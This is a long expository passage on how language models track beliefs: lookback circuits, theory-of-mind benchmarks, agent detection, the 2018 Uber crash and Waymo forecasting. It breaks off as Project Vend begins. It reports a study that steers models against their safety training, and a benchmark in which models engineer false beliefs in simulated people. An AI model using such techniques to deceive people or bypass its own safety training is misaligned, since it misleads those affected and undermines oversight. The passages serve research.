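Pushing Mistral's activations in random directions changed almost nothing, so the direction mattered. Steering also made Mistral better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek improved on one version and got worse on the other, and its score for both together hardly changed. That looks more like a shift in bias, with DeepSeek becoming more likely to answer that characters are mistaken.

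### How a model finds Carla's coffee

Steering shows that certain activations influence the answer, but not how the model computes the answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

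The researchers found that the model solves this with "lookbacks". It stores a reference next to a piece of information and puts a copy of the reference at the place in the text where it will need that information. An attention head then matches the two copies and fetches what is stored there. For Carla's cup, the process has four steps:

1. The model labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
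2. It copies the labels of the character and object to the position of the drink. The position of "coffee" now holds the labels "second character, second object, second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the end of the text, where the answer will appear. Attention finds the drink with matching labels and fetches its label, "second drink".
4. Attention uses that label to find the word "coffee" and fetches it as the answer.

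A model processes a story before it reaches the question, so it makes sense to store labels that can be used to answer many questions, even if the model must then fetch a label before the word.

The evidence comes from copying activations from one run of the model into another. In one experiment, the first drink in the original story was beer, and the right answer for Carla's cup was coffee. The other story introduced Carla and her cup first and used new drinks, so the right answer was its first drink, tea. The researchers copied the activations at the end of that text into the run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from coffee to tea, so the activations already carried the word "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to beer, which is the first drink in the original story but wrong for Carla's cup in both. At those layers,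 the activations must have carried the label "first drink" and not the word "tea".

Another experiment tested the labels stored with the drinks. The researchers reversed the order of the two sentences and transplanted the activations for "beer" and "coffee" to the same words in the other version, so that only their labels changed. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 made the model answer with the other drink.

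Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories on which the model had answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also report results for a larger Llama model and for Qwen2.5-14B. Labels based on order may become less reliable in longer stories. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how these labels fail as a text introduces more things, and proposes that models also search for the name in the question or use a direct pointer to the answer.

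### When one character can see the other

In the basic story, Bob knows nothing about the cup, so the right answer to a question about his belief is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer is "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues found another lookback that makes this change. The model forms a label at the sentence about who can see whom and copies it to the words of the question. By matching the two copies, the model brings information about Carla into its answer about Bob. The researchers think this information is her order label, but they can't confirm this with stories that have only two characters.

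To test this, they took activations from a story in which the character could see and transplanted them into one in which the character couldn't. Between layers 10 and 23, transplanting the activations for the sentence about seeing was enough to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. After layer 31, transplanting those for the question was enough. In the layers between, both transplants were needed, as one would expect if the model has to match two copies of a label.

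The best evidence that the model tracks beliefs is that its answer about Bob changes with what Bob could see, even though the drinks stay the same. The stored link between Carla, the cup and the coffee is weaker evidence, because nobody swaps the drinks in these stories and the link could simply be a record of who filled what. The model therefore stores records for named characters and uses what each one could observe to determine which records apply.

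### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

A record can be out of date without belonging to a mind. Suppose a food truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane. Alice, who didn't see it leave, still believes it is on Elm Avenue, and a photograph taken before the move still shows it there. Likewise, a copy of a list in the programming language Python keeps its old values when the original changes.

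Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared how Qwen2.5-14B handles outdated beliefs, photographs and lists. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time and measured how far the answer shifted. Largely the same heads detected that a belief, photograph or list was outdated. The heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code. Other heads in later layers then retrieved the answer.

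The researchers also steered the heads that detect outdated beliefs. On questions about beliefs, a direction derived from photographs worked slightly better than one derived from beliefs, and a direction derived from code had 75% of the belief direction's effect. The belief direction transferred less well to the other domains. It had 68% of the photograph direction's effect on questions about photographs and 36% of the code direction's effect on questions about code. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) similarly describe a general mechanism that selects which version of a value to use, and they treat belief as one case of it.

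People seem to differ from language models in this respect, since one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that language models also have circuits specific to beliefs. But the attention heads they found can't be how a model recognizes that Alice has a mind and a photograph doesn't, because those heads function in much the same way for both.

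### Whether the model first decides what has a mind

When asked directly what has a mind, language models can give different answers from people. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) had three small models rate various things from 0 to 10 on having a mind. The models gave animals an average of 4.0, while 500 people gave them 6.3. The models' ratings for chatbots, technology and natural things such as the ocean were close to people's.

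When the researchers counteracted an effect of safety training inside the models, the rating for animals rose to 5.6 and the rating for chatbots rose from 2.4 to 4.4. The models' ratings of people did not change significantly, and neither did their scores on tests of reasoning about other minds. Because those tests are mostly about people, the results provide little evidence about whether models can track the beliefs of a peanut or a machine without first judging whether it has a mind.

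Prakash and colleagues' experiments don't test whether the model can work out which things in a story could have beliefs, because their prompt instructed it to track the belief of each character. A direct test would drop that instruction and combine the belief stories with the peanut stories.

For example, a seller fills a bottle with beer. The seller is a woman, a vending machine that chats and worries, or an ordinary vending machine. Someone then replaces the beer with water, in or out of the seller's sight. The model has to complete the sentence "The seller announced that the bottle contained". For the woman and the chatty machine, the answer should depend on whether the seller saw the swap. The ordinary machine plays a recorded message, so it should announce beer either way.

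If the model gets this right, researchers could look for activations that the woman and the chatty machine share and the ordinary machine lacks, then copy them into the run with the ordinary machine. If the model's prediction began to depend on what was in the machine's view, and removing the same activations from the chatty machine had the opposite effect, the model would be deciding what has a mind before it tracks beliefs. If it tracked beliefs for the ordinary machine all along, its belief records would probably be a general way of keeping track of anything that acts in a sentence.

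## What theory-of-mind benchmarks test and what they take for granted

Most evidence of how well language models reason about minds comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. The most common kind of question is the false-belief task, usually a short story like the one about Sally and Anne.

### One story and its controls

In one such story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes back without knowing what has happened. The test-taker has to say where John thinks the cat is, and the right answer is the basket.

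This answer shows little on its own, because a model could get it right by choosing the first place mentioned in the story. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* mentions another shortcut, assuming that the main character will make a mistake. Three control questions catch these shortcuts. The first two ask where the cat really is and where Mark thinks it is. The third changes the story so that John watches Mark move the cat and then leaves for school.

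| Rule for answering | John, who missed the move | The cat's real place | Mark | John, if he watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Basket | Box | Box | Box |
| Always name the first place | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Always name the last place | Box | Box | Box | Box |
| Assume people are mistaken | Basket | Box | Basket | Basket |

None of the three shortcuts gets every answer right, and random guessing would do so only once in 16 attempts. Swapping the box and the basket in half of the stories also detects a model that favors one of the words.

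### The dispute over early scores

The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models on the cat story and others like it in early 2023. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 98%, and Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds on these tasks.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed some details of the stories. When the containers were transparent, so that John could see the cat as he came in, GPT-3.5 still gave a 94% probability that John thought the cat was where he had left it. It made the same mistake when Mark had phoned John to say he had moved the cat. It also gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat, thought it was still in the basket.

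In another story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 predicted that she would believe the label even if she could not read, or if she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In a version with a transparent bag, the model guessed that Sam loves eating popcorn, but adding a space before one sentence changed its guess to chocolate.

In nearly all of Ullman's eight alterations, the character should have a true belief. A model that predicted false beliefs by default would therefore pass the original stories and fail the altered ones, as GPT-3.5 did. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a good average score. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but cannot work out 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

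Natalie Shapira and colleagues raised similar doubts in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen investigated why models failed on tasks with transparent containers. The models often did not infer that someone who sees such a container knows what is in it. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), spelling out such implications removes many of the errors. This suggests that the models lacked some common sense about seeing, but could often infer the right belief once the missing implication was stated.

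The final version of Kosinski's paper (2024) has 40 tasks with true-belief controls, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as six-year-olds. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), Pang, Pang and colleagues welcomed the controls but asked for further tests of simpler explanations, such as learned associations.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, but had trouble recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 beat people on the faux pas test, but possibly only because it was biased towards assuming that characters did not know things, and the test had too few controls to rule this out.

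Researchers also wrote harder tests. FANToM uses conversations in which one speaker leaves and later rejoins, so the model has to work out what that person missed. ExploreToM uses a program to generate stories in which people enter and leave rooms, move things and send each other messages. The program keeps track of what everyone believes and searches for stories that models get wrong. Sahin and colleagues report that, of two models from 2024, GPT-4o got 9% right on the stories chosen this way and Llama-3.1-70B got none.

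### What models could do by 2026

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on illustrated stories with questions between the parts. In one story, a boy called Leo asks his mother for a red toy car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot, but she doesn't hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot and tells him that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. The test-taker has to explain why Leo is surprised when he opens the bag. The answer is that he thought she meant the robot.

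A story counts as solved only if every answer is right. From the text alone, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93% of the 399 stories that need no pictures and GPT-5.4 solved 87%, compared with 76% for people. On stories mainly about beliefs, Claude solved 98%, GPT-5.4 solved 96% and people solved 84%.

The models' lead over people is less certain than their high scores. People solved only 25% of the stories of Leo's type, which may reflect the marking or the choice of participants more than human ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another model, marked the answers, although Chen and colleagues report that its marks closely matched those of human experts. Even so, a model that solves 98% of the belief stories clearly no longer has GPT-3.5's difficulties with the cat and the popcorn.

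*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can create beliefs in others instead of just recognising them. The model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she has left. It can move people and objects between rooms, but it cannot persuade anyone through conversation. One solution is to let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him out and then move her.

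GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. It did about as well at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about the same situations, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at creating them. GPT-5's results varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding, which suggests that its ability was less general. The human results exclude anyone who failed two simple trial tasks, so an unselected group would probably have done worse.

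A model can answer a question correctly and still be wrong about what the characters know. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to list the beliefs of everyone in a story, including beliefs about other people's beliefs. The benchmark has 895 short stories and 22,343 reference statements, some of which are plain facts about the story. The score combines the percentage of the model's statements that match the reference list with the percentage of that list the model found.

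Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at listing characters' beliefs, with 62%, but it answered 81% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing beliefs but last of nine models at answering questions. Some models answered every question about a story correctly yet listed a character as knowing about something that happened while that character was away.

These examples are better evidence than the 62% score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 decided which statements matched, so the score partly measures agreement between models. With Llama 3.3 as the judge instead, scores rose 14 to 19 points, though the ranking stayed much the same. Bawatneh and colleagues report no human score on this task, and the newest models they tested date from 2025.

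### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In a 2025 position paper, Matthew Riemer and colleagues called theory-of-mind benchmarks "broken" for language models because most do not test how a model adapts to a new partner. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond sensibly to them. For example, a player may correctly predict that an opponent will always play rock but still play scissors a third of the time.

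We can usually assume that a person who expects an opponent to play rock will play paper. Riemer and colleagues argue that we cannot assume this of a language model, because its answers to related questions may be inconsistent. GPT-3.5 had given inconsistent answers to Ullman's version of the cat story. It assigned a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, but only a 54% probability to him looking for it there.

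Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models act on what they know about a partner. Two copies of a model have to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. One plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, for example, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The word they should choose depends on what each player knows:

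- If both know the other's job, they should choose "stitches", which fits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's job, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

Fourteen models each played 90 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most other models did so in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word 6% of the time. When neither player knew the other's job, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had difficulty without that instruction.

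The last condition is less clear-cut than the scoring implies. A tailor who reads "scalpel" and "stitches" could guess that the other player works in medicine, and a surgeon could make a similar guess from "fabric". Both might then sensibly choose "stitches", but Rocca and colleagues would not count this as the expected match. They have no human scores to show what people do. Apart from two Gemini models, they tested only models with at most 31 billion parameters, so the low scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

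*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used repeated games, in which a player can learn about an opponent. In one game, an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that predicted how the employee would react to its choices. People earned about 27 points per round and GPT-5 earned 26.6, not a significant difference.

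GPT-4.1 averaged only 18.5 and shirked in about 95% of rounds. Its average rose to 27.8 when it had to predict the employer's choice before making its own. This fits Riemer and colleagues' distinction, since the model could make useful predictions but did not use them until prompted. Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more with this prompt, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Some of the improvement probably came from varying its choices, which made it harder to exploit.

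The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 beat the human average against all of them. It did better as the programs became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. So the claim that language models cannot adapt to a partner was already out of date for GPT-5 in simple games. But success in one game does not guarantee success in another. Sahin and colleagues mention Decrypto, a game in which players must consider what their teammates and opponents know. The models tested on it did worse than people and worse than simple programs that compare the meanings of words.

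Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, examined whether raising a model's benchmark score makes it more useful. They applied up to four methods that improve such scores to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, two that change the prompt and two that involve further training. The models then worked with simulated users on mathematics, physics, coding and editing, among other tasks.

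None of the methods significantly improved the results on these tasks. On one set of problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.2% without them and 83.4% with the best one. In conversations about emotional problems, some methods significantly improved GPT-4o's ratings, but the largest overall gain for either model was 0.21 points, and the best versions scored about 7.5. In a study with 100 people, the improvements were often too small for users to notice.

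This shows that a higher benchmark score is weak evidence that a model will be a better partner. Understanding users may still be important. A physics problem may require little insight into the person asking, and a training method may teach a model to handle stories without improving its understanding of people.

### Keeping track of who saw what

Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to find out which part of these tasks is difficult for models. They divided the work into three steps:

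1. A language model translates the story into a formal list of starting conditions and actions.
2. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order and records the situation after each one. It ignores any action that is impossible, such as taking something from a closed cupboard.
3. The language model answers the question using this record.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on FANToM, MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM, the three benchmarks used to test the method. MMToM-QA is about a person looking for things at home, and MuMa-ToM is about several people who act and talk.

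| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reasoning step by step | 61 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with the formal list of actions | 77 | 80 | 75 |
| GPT-4o with the program's record | 88 | 89 | 80 |
| People | 83 | 94 | 88 |

Translating the story produced much of the improvement, and the program's record added more. Yi and colleagues conclude that models make errors on such benchmarks mainly because they misread events and lose track of the situation, not because they can't reason about beliefs.

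That conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning about beliefs. The program also records which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard, so it does part of the belief inference itself. In the cat story, it records that John saw the cat go into the basket but did not see it go into the box, which practically gives the answer. The results show that this part of the inference is mostly record-keeping, which fits Sahin and colleagues' finding that a language model handles outdated beliefs, photographs and lists in much the same way.

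Even with a good record, the model still has to do some reasoning. Yi and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from the first two benchmarks. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete, and in the other 27, the model drew the wrong conclusion from a correct record. In one story, for example, Karen saw some chips in the microwave and left them there. The model concluded that she had been looking for chips.

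### The agents come with the story

In Yi and colleagues' method, the language model has to sort everything in a story into agents, places, objects and spoken messages. Mistakes at this stage can cause errors in every later step. In one case, the model classified a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of an object. The program then did not open it, and the record no longer showed what was inside.

Mistaking an object for an agent could do similar damage, but a model has few chances to make that mistake in these stories. The method defines agents as "people mentioned in the narrative", and a name or a job is usually enough to identify them. A security camera would be a harder case, since the model would have to treat it either as an object that saw nothing or as an agent with beliefs about what it had filmed.

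Other benchmarks make it just as easy to tell which things are agents. Leo and his mother are obviously people. The false-belief stories in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) always have two named characters who move something. In Rocca and colleagues' word game, even a player who does not know the other's job knows that there is another player. Slater and colleagues' characters have beliefs but no goals of their own, and they stay where they are until the model moves them, but the task still specifies who they are.

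The same assumption appears in theoretical work. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes theory of mind as learning to understand how "an agent or class of agents" thinks, which takes for granted that the learner already knows which things are agents.

A high score on these benchmarks is evidence that a model can infer the beliefs of something it already knows to be an agent. Where agents aren't labelled, the model would also have to find them. Suppose a system recognises 80% of the agents around it and correctly infers the beliefs of 95% of those. It would correctly infer the beliefs of only 76% of all the agents, but it would score 95% on a benchmark that names them all.

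The benchmarks are even less informative about whether a model sees agents where there are none. A model that treated everything in a story as having a mind could still get full marks, because the questions are almost never about things without minds. The first false-belief tests had a similar problem, since their main character was always wrong and they could not detect a model that assumed people are mistaken.

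Bawatneh and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to testing whether models can identify agents, because the model has to work out whose beliefs to list. A model would lose marks for listing a ball's beliefs, but it would also lose marks for inventing a belief for a real character, and the score does not separate the two errors. It therefore does not show how often models mistake objects for agents. The stories are also about people and their relationships, so they contain few objects that a model might take for agents.

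Sahin and colleagues replaced Alice with a photograph in their food-truck stories. But they asked either where Alice would go or what the photograph showed, so the wording already indicated which of the two could act.

### Putting something else in the witness's place

No benchmark seems to replace the witness with a camera, a statue, a robot or a sleeping person to see whether the model answers differently. A small set of matched stories could test this.

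Suppose a museum curator, Ines, hides a key in a vase and goes home. A cleaner then moves the key to a drawer. Four versions of the story differ only in what is in the corner of the room. In each version, the model has to determine whether Ines could learn the key's new location from whatever is in the corner, and whether that thing would leave the building if a loud fire alarm went off that night.

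| In the corner | Could Ines learn from it where the key is? | Would it leave? |
|---|---|---|
| A guard who is awake | Yes | Yes |
| A guard who is asleep | No | Yes |
| A camera that is recording | Yes | No |
| A wax figure of a guard | No | No |

The first question is about information and the second is about goals. A model that treated anything with information about the key as an agent would predict that the camera leaves and the sleeping guard stays. Neither question mentions thoughts or beliefs, so the wording does not reveal which things have minds.

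Current models would almost certainly pass this version, because the words "guard" and "wax figure" make the answers obvious. A harder version could always call the thing in the corner "Max" and provide only indirect clues. In one story, Max might have stood there since eight and kept checking the time. In another, Max might have stood there since 1987 and needed dusting. With enough such stories, researchers could count how often a model predicts that the guards will leave and how often it predicts the same of the camera or the wax figure. They could then calculate the model's sensitivity and bias from those two rates, as with the videos of girls and balls.

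A test item about a robot would need one more question, because the robot's makers might have programmed it to leave through the main door whenever an alarm sounds. It would then leave just as a guard would. If the main door were blocked, the guard would look for another way out, but a robot with only that rule would keep driving into the door.

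## A self-driving car that gave a pedestrian no goal

A self-driving car has to work out from sensor data which of the things around it are people. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, failed to do this and hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. She died at the scene. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

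The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report* describe how the software predicted what other road users would do and what it predicted about the woman from moment to moment.

### How a class became a goal

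The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The class determined which goals the object could have. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to generate several possible paths.

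Three of its rules mattered in Tempe:

- An object classed as "other" got no goal. The software assumed that it would stay where it was, and did not consider it a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history, as if the object had only just appeared.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software might still predict from the person's movement that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

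### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, a little over 100 metres ahead. The table shows how the software classified her from then on and where it expected her to go. "Next lane" means the lane to the left of the car.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
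| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software tracked the woman until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it classified her as "other", it treated her as a stationary object, which is the missed agent error. At other times it treated her as an agent but gave her the wrong goal. For one second, starting 2.5 seconds before impact, it took her for a cyclist and predicted that she would ride along the lane she was walking across.

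An observer could have predicted the collision without knowing what the pedestrian wanted, just as one can predict the path of a rolling ball. She was walking from left to right, and a line through her successive positions would have led into the car's lane. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it often had neither a goal nor a direction of movement from which to predict her path.

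By 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software classed her as an unknown, stationary object and planned to steer round her on the right. This would work only if she stood still, but she was walking to the right. The plan became impossible 0.3 seconds later, and the software detected an emergency only then. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next intersection.

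### What else failed

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, it only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

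According to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at 0.71 g as soon as the software recognised the emergency, without this delay, would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. However, the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept the impact speed above 30 mph.

The car, a Volvo, also had a factory-fitted system that could brake for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It braked only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path.

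The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road or the automated system.

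The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. About five months earlier, the company had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras that filmed them. Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Operators said they routinely saw this, and the company trained them for it with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, yet its software still did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. The other factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

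### How much weight the missed agent bears

The wrong predictions largely explain why the car did not brake in time. Braking within the software's normal limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. If the software had predicted then that the woman would keep crossing, the car could have stopped without emergency braking or help from the Volvo system or the operator. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left about 48 metres, which is barely enough allowing for delays in the software and brakes.

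The wrong predictions only partly explain her death. The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes, and criticised Uber for removing safeguards against them. An attentive operator or the Volvo system could probably have prevented the crash even if Uber's software had made the same predictions.

It is less clear which of the software's rules did the most damage. The NTSB attributes both the wrong classifications and the wrong predicted paths to the lack of a crosswalk, because the software was not designed to account for people crossing elsewhere. If that is right, adding the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk might have corrected both. But if the software failed to recognise the pedestrian for some other reason, such as her bicycle, a new goal for pedestrians would not have applied to her, and keeping her tracking history would have been more useful.

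Uber made both changes before it resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. Its software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, and it kept an object's tracking history when the class changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash, and left the Volvo system on.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. According to the NTSB, the company reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. The simulation was Uber's own. Because the newer version combined several changes, the result does not show which one made the difference.

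### Braking for a picture

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. After removing it, the company saw no increase in hard braking for nonexistent hazards, although it had tested this only at low speeds.

False alarms can also cause crashes. CarExpert reports in *Active safety system mistakes billboard for reality and this is the result* that an L9, an SUV made by the Chinese company Li Auto, braked to a stop because of vans pictured on a billboard above the road. Its owner said that another car then hit it from behind. Nobody was hurt. Li Auto confirmed that the safety system had mistaken an advertisement for a real vehicle. Carscoops points out that this happened even though the car had lidar and radar as well as cameras.

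The vans were false agents because the system detected road users who did not exist. But a car should also brake for an empty van parked in its lane, so the incident does not show that the system attributed a goal to the picture. A similar story about people is less well documented. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* repeats a report in The Telegraph that a driverless vehicle made an emergency stop for life-sized pictures of actors on the side of a bus.

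### Predicting everyone's movements together

Uber's designers wrote down which goals each class of object could have. Newer systems can instead learn from recorded traffic what road users tend to do. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues describe a family of such models at the robotaxi company Waymo. They trained the models on about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers.

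The input for each road user is its position, heading, velocity and size over the previous five seconds. The models also receive the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights. They then predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, which can include the self-driving car itself. They do this in short steps, choosing each movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word:

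P(everyone's next moves) = P(next move of road user 1) × … × P(next move of road user 8)

Each probability on the right depends on the scene and on what all eight have done so far. The models treat moves within one step as independent, but all eight can respond to them in the next step.

Joint prediction forecasts road users together, while marginal prediction forecasts each one separately. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) notes that marginal prediction often fails to capture how road users interact. Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a narrow crossing at the same time, and each goes first half the time. Separate forecasts would give each a 50% chance of going. Combining those forecasts as if they were independent would give a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait. A joint model can learn that when one goes, the other nearly always waits.

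The Waymo models output movements, not goals. If a model has learned that people who step off the kerb usually continue to the other side, its forecasts will look as if it had attributed the goal of crossing to them. A better test would be whether it predicts that a pedestrian will go round an unexpected obstacle and still cross, as the dog in the hallway went round the chair. The usual scores do not test this directly. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), researchers mostly measure how far predicted paths are from recorded ones. Baniodeh and colleagues also tested their models by having them drive in simulation, and performance improved with more training compute.

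Other Waymo software deals with intentions more explicitly. Waymo (2026) describes a model called ReD, which simulates how a careful human driver handles uncertainty about what other road users intend, and then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both.

A model like the one Baniodeh and colleagues describe should be less prone to the failure in Tempe. Class is not among the features they list for each road user, so a change of class would not by itself change the predicted path. But other software has to find the road users and link their positions over time. If that software treated a person as a new object every half second, the model would never receive five seconds of history for that person.

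According to *ForeSight* (2025), most forecasting methods assume error-free inputs and so perform worse in real conditions. The paper's system learns to detect objects and forecast their movements together, passing information in both directions between the two tasks, so a forecast of where a person is going can help the system detect that person in the next set of images.

In Waymo's current design, much of the sorting also happens before the forecast. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows one component turning sensor data into a set of objects and another using them to produce "agent predictions". The second component also receives a numerical summary of the sensor data, which might help when the first has missed or misdescribed an object. A vision-language model also contributes to the forecast. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle,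 which may be a reason to turn round even if the lane beside it is clear.

The classes themselves can be crude. In Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), researchers who studied videos of self-driving cars note that such systems count every human shape as a pedestrian, whether marching in a demonstration or running for a bus. A human driver would expect the runner to cross suddenly if the bus were on the other side of the road. A forecasting model might learn to expect this too, but the class "pedestrian" does not distinguish the runner from the marcher.

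By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver. Tsui reports that they had at least 82% fewer crashes than average human drivers over the same distance in each of three categories, including crashes that caused injuries. These figures come from the company, and because they cover the car as a whole, they do not measure how often its software misses an agent and avoids a crash anyway.

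## Language-model agents that were wrong about who they were dealing with

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as email, a browser or a shop till. It usually encounters people only as text. A car's sensors can at least confirm that something solid is in the road, but a name in a conversation could belong to a customer, a program or nobody.

### The shopkeeper and Sarah

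Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the AI company and the safety-testing firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for paying. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions described it as a "digital agent" and explained that people at Andon Labs could restock the shop for an hourly fee.

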